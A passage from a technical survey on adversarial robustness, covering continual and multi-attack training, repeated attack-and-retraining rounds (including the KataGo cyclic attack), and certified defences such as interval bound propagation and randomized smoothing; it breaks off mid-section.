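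Maini and colleagues also left the L2 attack out of their MNIST training, and accuracy under L2 PGD fell by only 2%. The geometry of the attack limits may explain this. A linear classifier that resists every change within the L1 limit ε₁ and every change within the L-infinity limit ε∞ also resists any weighted average of those changes, and a network that is nearly linear around each image should behave similarly. These averages include every change with an L2 length of up to √(ε₁ε∞). With limits of 10 and 0.3, that length is 1.7, not far below the L2 radius of 2 used in the test.

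This argument doesn't extend to warped or recoloured images. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a set of varied attacks for ImageNet, four of them new, and found that existing defences gave little protection against kinds of attack they hadn't been trained on. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training against elastic deformation, which stretches the image like rubber, sometimes even made networks less robust to other changes.

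*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tries to protect against unknown attacks by redefining the limit on how much an attacker can change an image. It trains against any change that stays small according to a neural network's measure of visual similarity, which is meant to approximate what people notice. The general problem was still unsolved in 2023, when *MultiRobustBench* tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved, but every model did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the worst of the 180 attacks. This test is severe because it always includes the strongest settings.

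### An early cascade

A defender who can't foresee every attack can add new ones to training as they appear. *Hardening Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Cascades* tried an early version of this in 2018, with four attacks in increasing order of reputed strength. These were FGSM, an attack that shifts the network's output probabilities, one that penalises a mixture of L1 and L2 distance, and PGD. At each stage, training continued from the previous weights. The current attack supplied 80% of the adversarial examples, and the earlier attacks shared the other 20% to preserve the network's robustness to them.

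On CIFAR-10, the final network misclassified 10.6%, 11.0%, 23.9% and 62.5% of examples from the four attacks, in that order. Its error rates averaged 2.65 points lower than those of four specialist networks, each tested on its own attack. Starting each stage from the original weights gave dismal results, according to the paper.

However, the attacks were weak. The mixed-distance attack took only five iterations in the main CIFAR-10 test. Doubling its iterations and search steps raised the error rate from 23.9% to 93.9%. That attack has no fixed radius, so some of the extra successes may come from larger changes to the images, but the 23.9% figure is clearly weak evidence of how well the classifier would resist a determined attacker.

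When trained without FGSM, the cascade had an error rate of 24.7% on FGSM examples, compared with 86.2% for an undefended network. But its training still included PGD, which searches the same kind of L-infinity changes more thoroughly. The test therefore shows transfer from a stronger attack to a weaker one of the same kind, which is much easier than transfer to a new kind.

### Continual robust training

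*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that differ in kind. In its scenario, a company deploys a hardened model and later learns of a new attack. The model must already have some resistance to the new attack, and within a grace period it must again meet a stricter standard against all known attacks. Retraining from scratch may take too long, and a model that is never updated would have to resist attacks nobody has described yet.

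Their approach trains a network against one attack for 100 epochs and then fine-tunes it for 10 epochs whenever a new attack appears. To reduce forgetting, they add a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's class scores:

$$R = \text{average of } d(x) \text{ over the images}, \qquad d(x) = \max_{z\in C(x)} \|s(z) - s(x)\|_2$$

C(x) is the set of attacked versions of image x, s gives the scores, and d(x) is the farthest the attack can move those scores. The training loss becomes the adversarial loss plus λR, usually with λ = 0.5. TRADES has a similar penalty but compares probabilities instead of scores. Dai and colleagues estimate the maximum with a one-step attack to save time.

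The penalty comes from a bound on how much the average losses L₁ and L₂ under two attacks can differ. If L₁ is the larger, then with probability at least 1 − ρ over a sample of n images:

$$L_1 - L_2 \;\le\; M_1\,(R_1 + R_2) + M_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

R₁ and R₂ are the values of R for the two attacks on that sample. M₁ limits how fast the loss changes with the scores, M₂ is the largest possible loss, and the last term covers sampling error. In the proof, the losses on two attacked versions of an image differ by at most M₁ times the distance between their scores, and that distance is at most the sum of the two versions' distances from the clean scores.

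This motivates the penalty but guarantees very little. For cross-entropy, M₁ can be √2, so if the two attacks move the scores by averages of 1 and 2, the losses may still differ by 4.2. Random guessing among ten classes has a loss of only 2.3. A small gap between the losses doesn't make a network accurate either, since a network that gives every image the same scores has no gap. While the second attack is unknown, the defender can penalise only R₁.

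### What the network forgets

Dai and colleagues tested a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with L2 changes first, then small spatial warps, then L-infinity changes and finally colour shifts. When they fine-tuned only on the newest attack, accuracy in percent was as follows, without the penalty and then with it:

| Newest attack | L2 | Warping | L-infinity | Colour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 69.7 / 69.8 | 2.1 / 48.2 | 28.4 / 34.0 | 44.9 / 65.5 |
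| Warping | 45.5 / 62.2 | 54.5 / 61.5 | 6.1 / 21.4 | 42.0 / 70.9 |
| L-infinity | 70.5 / 69.2 | 11.2 / 47.3 | 41.6 / 42.1 | 63.5 / 68.6 |
| Colour shifts | 66.5 / 61.6 | 3.9 / 25.8 | 29.6 / 27.4 | 69.0 / 69.3 |

Over the next two updates, accuracy under warping fell from 54.5% to 3.9% without the penalty, and still fell from 61.5% to 25.8% with it. Resistance to L2 changes dropped after training on warps and returned after training on L-infinity changes, presumably because L2 changes are more like L-infinity changes than like warps. The penalty helped most clearly before any fine-tuning, when it raised accuracy under warping, which the classifier had not yet trained on, from 2.1% to 48.2%.

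Replaying old attacks works better than the penalty alone. Dai and colleagues used a rule from Croce and Hein that picks one known attack for each batch, favoring attacks with a high recent loss. After training on all four attacks, the model with replay alone classified 29.4% of images correctly under every attack, and adding the penalty raised this to 34.9%. Fine-tuning on only the newest attack gave 2.5% without the penalty and 19.2% with it. A defender can always regenerate the old examples because the attack programs still exist, whereas many systems that learn tasks in sequence can't recover theirs.

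That assumes the defender has the program. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, study the harder case in which the defender has only a few examples of each new attack, and still treat forgetting as a major problem. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) found that protection against past attacks weakened as training went on. Its remedy uses several specialised parts of a network and, as new attacks arrive, adds routers that decide how to combine those parts.

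### Is updating cheaper than starting again?

The answer depends on what the defender would otherwise do. These are the CIFAR-10 results after all four attacks, with the total training time:

| Training | Clean | Average over attacks | Any of the four | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, worst attack | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 |
| From scratch, average | 87.8% | 54.5% | 30.4% | 51.6 |
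| From scratch, random attack per batch | 86.3% | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13.2 |
| Updates with replay and the penalty | 87.6% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 26.9 |
| Updates on the worst attack, no penalty | 83.6% | 57.7% | 36.0% | 26.8 |

The penalised updates took less than half as long as worst-case training from scratch, but twice as long as training once with random attacks. Training against the first attack took 17.2 hours, most of the total. An appendix lists 11.2 hours for that step instead, which would reduce the total to about 21 hours.

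The penalty looks less essential given the last row, which adds up the times of the separate steps. Worst-case updates without the penalty took about as long in total and protected slightly more images against all four attacks, though clean accuracy was four points lower.

Updating has a clearer advantage once a model is in use, because a defender who has to respond quickly would care more about the time each update takes than about the total time. Each penalised update took about three hours, while retraining from scratch with random attacks took 11 to 12 hours.

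The results were weaker on other data. On Imagenette, the classifier withstood all four attacks on 42.6% of images after penalised updates, compared with 55.3% after worst-case training from scratch. On CIFAR-100, the penalty generally did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether updating or retraining is better.

### What the order of attacks can change

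The order in which a network trains on attacks affects how well it balances protection against them. The cascade did better with weak attacks first than with the reverse order, although the paper gives no figures. Dai and colleagues also ran their four attacks in a different order, starting with L-infinity and ending with L2. Worst-case updates then protected 41.5% of images against all four, up from 36.0%, and beat worst-case training from scratch. Replay alone rose from 29.4% to 37.2%, while replay with the penalty rose only from 34.9% to 38.2%, which suggests that a good first attack can provide much of the penalty's benefit.

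Different kinds of attack have no clear order of strength, so it is harder to say in advance which should come first. The L-infinity network may have been a better starting point because it already resisted 14.9% of warps, compared with 2.1% for the L2 network, but a defender can make this comparison only for known attacks.

No training sequence can include an attack that nobody has thought of. When Dai and colleagues trained networks on a single attack and tested them on twelve kinds, the network trained on L2 attacks classified only 0.1% of images correctly under all twelve. Adding a penalty to the training raised this to 5.9%. The best network in the comparison, which used random noise in its penalty, reached 8.4%, still below the 10% that guessing would have scored. A defender can update a classifier against a new kind of attack only after learning of it, so someone who keeps the attack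 secret can go on using it.

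## Do repeated rounds of attack and retraining settle down?

Repeated rounds of attack and retraining can go on forever without making a model any harder to fool. Training on every past attack instead of only the latest helps, but even then the rounds had not settled when researchers ran short of computing power. A newly trained attacker still won 59% of its games against the Go program KataGo after nine rounds of hardening.

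In repeated rounds of attack and retraining, each attack is a response to the latest defence, which makes the process a game between two players. This differs from continual training on a fixed series of attack types, where the next attack doesn't depend on the defence.

### Two detectors and two attacks

Suppose a defender can choose between two detectors and an attacker between two attacks. Each detector catches its own attack 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time:

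| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Detector 2 | 10% | 90% |

If the defender retrains only on the latest attack, the game goes like this:

1. The attacker uses attack 1, and the defender trains detector 1, which catches 90% of it.
2. The attacker switches to attack 2. Detector 1 catches 10% of it, so the defender retrains and gets detector 2.
3. The attacker goes back to attack 1, and detector 2 catches 10% of it.

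This cycle never ends. Each retraining raises the catch rate on the attack the defender has just seen from 10% to 90%, which looks like success, but the retrained detector always catches only 10% of the next attack.

Now suppose that both players respond to the whole history. The defender picks the detector that does best against all past attacks together, and the attacker picks the attack that does best against all past detectors. Game theorists call this fictitious play. The players still switch back and forth, but less and less often, and each detector's share of the rounds approaches one half. A defender who draws one of the past detectors at random for each input then catches either attack at a rate of

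$$0.5 \times 90\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 50\%$$

An even mix on both sides is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

The approach to 50% is slow. If players repeat their last choice whenever two options tie, the mix of detectors swings from one side to the other, and at the far points of some of those swings it looks like this:

| Round | Share of the more common detector | Catch rate against the worse attack |
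|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 10% |
| 8 | 75% | 30% |
| 32 | 62.5% | 40% |
| 200 | 55% | 46% |
| 5,000 | 51% | 49.2% |

Halving the remaining gap takes four times as many rounds.

The improvement depends on picking a detector at random. A defender who used only the newest detector would still catch just 10% of attacks from someone who knew which detector was in use.

However, 50% is the limit only for these two detectors, and a single network trained on both attacks might do better. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh's network trained on the worse of the two attacks reached 62.5% accuracy under L1 attacks, while a coin toss between their two specialist networks would have averaged about 41%.

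### A linear classifier that never settles

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) showed in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that adversarial training can be a game of this kind. They studied a linear classifier and an attacker who can shift every feature by up to ε. They call a feature non-robust if its average for each class is within ε of zero, because the attacker can then push that average to zero or past it.

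Suppose a feature averages +0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other, and an attacker can shift it by up to ε = 0.5. Ordinary training gives the feature a positive weight. The attacker shifts it by 0.5 against the label, so the averages become −0.2 and +0.2, and a classifier retrained on the attacked data gives it a negative weight. The attacker now has to push the other way, which moves the averages to +0.8 and −0.8, and retraining makes the weight positive again.

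If wᵢ is the weight on a non-robust feature and t counts the rounds, then:

$$w_i^{(t)} > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; w_i^{(t+1)} \le 0, \qquad\quad w_i^{(t)} < 0 \;\Rightarrow\; w_i^{(t+1)} \ge 0$$

Balcan and colleagues prove that when a linear classifier is repeatedly attacked and retrained, its weights never converge for certain data with many non-robust features, provided that training penalises large weights strongly enough. Taking turns therefore misses the equilibrium between attacker and defender, in which the classifier puts no weight on non-robust features and is robust as a result. The defender can instead minimise the worst case directly, because a simple formula gives the worst attack on a linear model.

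The proof assumes that each player finds a complete best response before the other moves. This assumption fits hardening in rounds better than adversarial training within one run, where the weights change only slightly before the next attack.

### Why the guarantees don't carry over to deep networks

Whether a stable solution exists depends on the rules of the game. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved that their version has no equilibrium if both players must commit to a single choice, and that a random mix of classifiers can outperform any single one. This result differs from Balcan and colleagues' because the attacker here leaves an input alone when changing it wouldn't change the prediction. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) let both players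 randomise and showed that the game then always has approximate equilibria.

In Pinot and colleagues' experiments, a mix of networks kept 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive form of PGD, compared with 42% for adversarial training. That lead warrants some caution, since Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of two earlier randomised defences to 0%.

Knowing that an equilibrium exists doesn't help much if alternating rounds can't reach it. Fictitious play requires each player to find a best response, which nobody can do exactly for a deep network. *DiffFP* (2025), a paper on training competing agents, points out that a limited training budget cuts every response short, so the pool of past opponents fills with under-trained ones. In hardening, the defender then trains against attacks weaker than the strongest ones that exist.

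The number of possible strategies is also far larger than two. In a method called double oracle, each player keeps a pool of strategies, solves the small game between the two pools exactly, and then adds a best response to the other player's solution. This must end in a finite game, because the players run out of new strategies. But *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) proves that it can take at least 2^(k−1) rounds in a game whose number of states is proportional to k, even when each player's equilibrium mixes two strategies. With k = 30, that is more than 500 million rounds. The proof assumes that ties are always broken in the least helpful way, so typical games may finish much sooner, but a few dozen rounds are not guaranteed to be enough in general.

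Even where convergence theorems apply, they often concern the average over all rounds rather than the latest model. Balcan and colleagues cite work on learning rules whose average results approach an equilibrium while the players' choices keep cycling. To benefit from the average, a defender would have to store all the old networks and pick one at random, because averaging the weights of separately trained networks doesn't generally average their predictions.

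### What would count as settling?

The natural way to test whether the process is settling is to freeze the newest defender and train a fresh attacker against it. If the attacker's budget stays the same each round and its success rate falls towards some floor, the process is settling. A steady rise in the budget needed to reach a given success rate would be another sign. If neither happens, each round has only replaced one weakness with another.

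The floor doesn't have to be low. In the two-detector game, the process settles with half of all attacks getting through.

Researchers who train game-playing agents already use this test. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, an agent that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by playing against itself. In a small three-player version, fresh opponents trained to exploit Solly gained about 1.0 units per game on average against an early version but only about 0.25 against later ones, a drop that suggests the training was settling down.

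Results in larger games are less encouraging. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar test of agents trained with several two-player methods in the fighting game Street Fighter. Almost all were harder to exploit than an agent trained without a second player, but a new opponent eventually beat each of them more than half the time, and none was at or near an equilibrium.

The test can make a defender look better than it is, since a fresh attacker may fail only because its own training went badly. The KataGo experiments include a clear case of this.

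### Patches against a person detector

Bayer and colleagues repeated the cycle of attack and retraining five times with YOLOv10, a fast object detector, and then trained a sixth generation of patches. They tried four designs, adding either one or three new patches per round and training the detector on either the newest patches or all patches so far. They tested each version on patches not used in training.

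The detector was scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1, rising as it finds more people and falling with false alarms. It scored 0.59 on unaltered images and 0.52 when plain grey squares covered part of some people. The grey squares are the fairer baseline for judging patch attacks, because any patch hides something. Hardening barely affected the score on unaltered images.

Detectors trained on one new patch per round, with no old ones, performed poorly against nearly all patches, scoring 0.10 below the grey-square level on average and 0.16 below it in the worst case. With three new patches per round, each detector resisted the kind of patch it had just trained on but did worse than its predecessor against the previous round's patches. This is much like the cycle in the two-detector game.

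Keeping the old patches in training prevented this forgetting, and later detectors benefited from the larger collection, but the next round's patches still worked against them. Bayer and colleagues conclude that hardening only partly restored the detectors' performance under newer patches, and that adversarial training alone is not enough.

The attacks also seemed to improve when the defender kept old patches. Average precision under successive generations of patches followed what the paper calls a "wavy" downward trend. When the detector trained only on the newest patches, later ones did not become more damaging on average, so a better defence may have led the attacker to produce stronger patches. Bayer and colleagues found the same downward trend when they tried the patches on 21 detectors that had never been hardened.

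The effect of using three patches per round is less clear. Detectors scored higher than with one patch per round, which could mean either that the detectors were better or that the patches were weaker. Bayer and colleagues favour the second explanation, because the 21 unhardened detectors scored lower against several generations of patches from the three-patch design. But lower scores under attack would normally mean that the patches were stronger.

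Bayer and colleagues urge caution about all these results. They did not look for the best settings, and a different patch size, learning rate or training length might have produced stronger patches. They also optimised patches on one set of photographs and trained the detectors on another. In detector training, a patch was 75% to 90% as wide as the shorter side of the box around a person, but in the main test it was 50%. The unfamiliar size may account for some of the incomplete recovery.

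Six generations are also too few to show a trend. Each patch took about 3.5 hours to optimise on a high-end graphics card, so a round with three training patches and four test patches takes about a day, not counting any retraining of the detector. Bayer and colleagues leave open whether the process converges.

### Nine rounds with KataGo

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran a longer experiment in Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture stones by surrounding them. Go should favour the defender because the program KataGo plays far better than any person, an attacker can only make legal moves, and playing well in general doesn't inherently conflict with resisting attacks.

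KataGo is nevertheless vulnerable to the "cyclic attack", in which the attacker gets it to build a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late to save it. The original attacker loses to human amateurs but beat KataGo in 97% of games. It could query KataGo's network but had no access to the weights.

Tseng and colleagues started with that attacker and an unhardened KataGo. In each of nine rounds, they retrained KataGo, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Then they trained the attacker further against the new version.

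The defender also trained on games from every earlier round, partly by accident, because its store of recent games was large enough to hold them all. This probably helped each version resist all the earlier attackers. Each attacker could usually beat the older versions of KataGo too. The rounds therefore didn't cycle as they did in the two-detector game.

But KataGo remained vulnerable to the next attacker. How well it resists depends on how much it searches, which Tseng and colleagues measure in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. Strong versions are already superhuman at 64 visits. The ninth attacker won 59% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

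Training the final attacker took 26% as much computing as training the defender. The attacker's total includes the original attacker and all nine rounds of further training, and the defender's includes KataGo's original training and the attackers it was hardened against. The last round of attack training alone took under 4% of the defender's total, but an outsider would not have had the eight earlier attackers to build on.

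### Did the attacks become more expensive?

The cost of each round, in days of work for one V100 graphics processor, was:

| Round | Retraining KataGo | Training the attacker | Most visits the attacker trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
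| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

The ninth attacker, which Tseng and colleagues trained for longer, beat every earlier version of KataGo at 4,096 visits, including those that had seemed hard to attack. KataGo had looked increasingly robust by round 8 because attackers were making slow progress even against a version that searched very little. Tseng and colleagues think that several of the earlier attackers had got stuck. They had also capped the training in rounds 6 to 8, so the low visit counts in those rounds partly reflect the budget.

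*Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work for general readers, reports that attacking the defended versions took more computing than attacking the original. This seems true at high visit counts but not at lower ones. Tseng and colleagues trained two further attackers that had never played the intermediate versions. One started from the original cyclic attacker and used another 211 processor-days of training, less than the attacker's training took in round 1. It won 91% of games against the final KataGo at 512 visits but only 5% at 4,096. The other won 81% at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096.

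Nine rounds of attack and retraining made it harder to find an attack that works when KataGo searches deeply, but did little to stop attacks at moderate search. The two failed attacks at high visit counts are weak evidence of robustness, because the ninth attacker shows that successful attacks exist there. The original attacker also made little progress for hundreds of processor-days before suddenly finding a strategy that worked.

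Hardening also made KataGo a weaker player in ordinary games. With both at 4,096 visits, the original version beat the final one 66% of the time.

All nine attackers used some form of the cyclic attack. The second built a very large group for KataGo to surround, while the ninth used an almost minimal one. People find these variations about equally difficult, and anyone who knows how to beat one would almost certainly beat the rest. KataGo learned the variations without learning the general idea behind them.

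### Hand-picked positions and a different architecture

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had been trying a simpler defence since December 2022. A small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, started from hand-picked positions that contained cyclic groups. Tseng and colleagues attacked two of the resulting versions. They also trained their own version with a vision transformer, which compares all parts of the board at once, in place of KataGo's convolutional network.

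These are the win rates of a cyclic attacker trained against each version, with its total training compute as a share of the defender's:

| Defence | Attacker's compute | Win rate, 4,096 visits | Win rate, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 97% | not reported |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2023 | 13% | 47% | not reported |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% |
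| Nine rounds | 26% | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 467% | not reported | 78% |

The hand-picked positions worked very well against attacks that Wu knew about. After he added positions from two new attackers in early 2024, one attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the other's from 91% to 0%. But the next attacker needed only 293 processor-days of further training to win 75% of its games, compared with 1,098 for the December attacker. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December attacker learned slowly because of how they trained it. In any case, new attacks did not become rarer or need more computation as the defence continued.

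One of the two attackers that Wu added found an entirely different weakness. It got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, then used a rule against repeating positions to make that mistake disastrous. It won 91% of games at 512 visits but did worse against deeper search.

Nine rounds of attack and retraining did not clearly work better than training on hand-picked positions, even though a far larger share of the training games involved an attacker. The comparison isn't exact, because the networks, attackers and training budgets all differed. The repeated rounds may have worked somewhat better than the win rates suggest, since the ninth attacker had about twice as much training as the one that beat the May 2024 version.

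The transformer's 467% is also misleading, because the attacker inherited 2,223 processor-days of training from the original cyclic attacker and trained for only about 409 more against the transformer, which Tseng and colleagues had trained for just 563. The result still shows that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to judge such positions correctly.

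They still see some hope because defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. Over nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as retraining KataGo, so a way to find varied attacks with less computing would allow many more rounds. They also suggest methods that train a population of players.

### What has happened since

Later work on Go has mostly changed the network rather than added rounds of attack and retraining. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers, and cut the original cyclic attacker's average success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. It left the design of new attacks to future work. Training on Wu's hand-picked positions had also stopped the original attacker, so we can't infer from this result how the new network would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

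In the summer of 2026, KataGo itself moved to a transformer. The Go analysis service AI Sensei's announcement, *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but doesn't mention cyclic attacks. The obvious way to test whether the new networks resist them is to train a new attacker against those networks, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

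Outside Go, *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) had coding agents revise both attack and defence programs for two simulated robots, a self-driving car and a walking humanoid, over eight generations. Some defences adapted successfully, but some attacks kept breaking through. In generations 5 and 6, attacks on the humanoid began to target the new defence itself.

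Each robot had only one run, so the timing may be due to chance. But the two-detector game assumes that both players choose from fixed lists of options, and an attack on the defence itself breaks that assumption. If every new defence gives the attacker something new to attack, the lists keep growing, and training on the whole history can't prepare the defender for options that didn't exist yet.

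## What do certified defences guarantee that hardening does not?

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within the radius can alter the classifier's answer on a given image, whatever attack someone invents later. Testing a hardened classifier shows only that particular attacks failed. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, leading certified networks are provably right on only 35% to 40% of test images, while the most robust hardened network classifies 75.28% correctly under AutoAttack.

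Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe an adversarial example that a strong attack missed. They attacked an image of a handwritten eight with 200 steps of PGD from ten random starting points, and the network still classified it as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same range of permitted changes found a version that the network classified as a two.

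### What a certificate proves

If f_i is the network's score for class i, a certificate for an image x with label y is a proof that:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\;\min_{i \ne y}\big(f_y(x+\delta) - f_i(x+\delta)\big) > 0$$

The quantity in brackets is the margin by which the correct class beats class i. An attack searches for a δ that makes this margin negative, while a verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over all allowed δ and certifies the image if that bound is positive.

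Complete verifiers eventually settle every case, usually by branch and bound, which splits the problem into simpler ones according to whether particular units in the network are on or off. This takes exponentially long in the worst case. Incomplete verifiers are fast, but they fail to certify some safe images.

Bounds are also useful during training. If the training loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, gradient masking can't make the network look safer than it is.

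### Following a range through the network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest verifier that is also useful for training. It replaces every value in the network with a range and works out, layer by layer, which range can follow. If μ is the middle of each range and r is half its width, a linear layer with weights W and biases b gives:

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

|W| is the table of weights with all the minus signs removed.

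For example, a tiny network might have inputs x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, each of which an attacker may change by up to 0.1. One unit computes x₁ + x₂ − 0.9. The middle of its range is 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.9 = 0.1, and half the width is (1 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.2, so its output lies between −0.1 and 0.3. This output then passes through a ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so the verifier only has to apply it to the two ends of the range, which becomes 0 to 0.3.

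Another unit computes 2x₁ − x₂. Its range is 0.5 to 1.1, which is all positive, so the ReLU doesn't change it. If the margin of the correct class is this unit's output minus the other unit's, the margin is at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the verifier certifies the input.

At a radius of 0.15, the two ranges grow to 0.35–1.25 and 0–0.4. The lower limit on the margin is now −0.05, so the verifier cannot certify the input. The input is still safe, because the true minimum margin is 0.25. The verifier combined the lowest output of one unit with the highest output of the other, although no single input produces both.

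This kind of error builds up with depth. Suppose each layer has one unit that adds its two inputs and one that subtracts them, with biases large enough that the ReLUs change nothing. After two layers, the values are twice the original inputs plus a constant. The true range has therefore doubled, but IBP doubles it at each layer and gets four times the original. With inputs that can move by 0.1, the ranges are:

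| Layers | True range | Range from IBP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.2 | ±0.2 |
| 2 | ±0.2 | ±0.4 |
| 4 | ±0.4 | ±1.6 |
| 10 | ±3.2 | ±102.4 |

IBP needs only about as much computation as two passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch for ordinary training, 3.5 for IBP, 8.5 for adversarial training with seven PGD steps and two minutes for an earlier certified method.

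### Why the radius has to grow

To train with IBP, Gowal and colleagues build a worst-case set of scores for each image, with the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. They then mix the loss on those scores with the ordinary loss:

$$L = \kappa\, L_{\text{clean}} + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{bound}}(\varepsilon)$$

During training, the weight κ falls from 1, usually to one half, while the radius ε rises from zero to its final value. For CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues train for 100,000 updates, using clean images for the first 5,000 and raising the radius over the next 50,000. The final training radius is 10% larger than the radius they want to certify.

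The ramp is essential here. On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, every network trained without it reached at most 11.35% accuracy, which is exactly the share of test images that show a 1, so these networks almost certainly gave every image the same label.

Gowal and colleagues say they use the schedule mainly because the ranges explode inside larger networks. At full radius, an untrained network's ranges are so wide that the worst-case loss is enormous for every image. The easiest way to lower that loss is probably to shrink the weights until the output no longer depends on the image, which brings the ranges to zero width and the loss to ln 10. At a radius of zero, the bound equals the ordinary loss, so the network can learn the classes first and then adjust as the ranges widen.

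Training made the crude IBP bound surprisingly close to exact for Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. At 8/255, IBP alone certifies 31.56% of test images, and a far slower exact solver raises this only to 32.04%.

Certified training with IBP is therefore progressive in one sense, since the radius grows during the run, but it involves no attacker. The schedule also matters much more than in adversarial training, where Pang and colleagues found that a radius warm-up at 8/255 made practically no difference. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still uses a ramp, raising the radius from zero to 8/255 over the first 100 of 200 epochs while training a network with CROWN-IBP, which combines IBP with tighter bounds.

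Other certified methods can work without a ramp. Some limit a network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most its scores can change per unit of change in the input. If the margin is 2 and can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, no input change shorter than 0.5 can alter the answer. The image classifiers in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) use such a limit and are trained at a fixed radius.

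One might expect tighter bounds to be better for training than IBP's loose ones. In fact they have consistently done worse, as Melis and colleagues report, and one explanation is that they make the loss less continuous and so harder to minimise. The best recent methods for standard ReLU networks keep IBP but use only a little of it, mixed with an ordinary attack:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{bound}}$$

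Melis and colleagues varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. As α decreased, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose steadily, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. With such a mixture, the training loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst case, so the guarantee comes from a complete verifier that checks the finished network.

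### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing gets its guarantee from statistics and works with a network of any size or design. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define a classifier that runs the underlying network on many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the class the network chooses most often. The noise added to each pixel value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

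Let p_A be a lower limit on the probability of the top class under this noise, and p_B an upper limit on the probability of any other class. No change with an L2 length below R can alter the answer, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If we know only that the other classes share the remaining probability, the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

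With σ = 0.5 and a top-class probability of at least 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The radius would be 1.16 at a probability of 0.99 and 0.13 at 0.6.

Cohen and colleagues show that, if 90% of the noisy images fall on the correct side of the boundary between classes, the worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Such a boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the original image. If the attacker moves the image 0.3 towards it, 75% of the noisy images are still on the correct side, and the share falls to 50% only at 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the two probabilities alone can't justify a larger radius.

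Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates them by sampling. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses 100 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image to pick the class and 10,000 more to estimate its probability, with a 0.1% chance of error. If the lower limit on that probability is below one half, the classifier abstains. At this setting, certifying 10,000 test images would produce up to ten false certificates on average.

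Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on the probability is only about 0.9993, which allows a radius of at most 3.2σ. A larger σ allows larger radii, but the extra noise lowers clean accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet show both effects:

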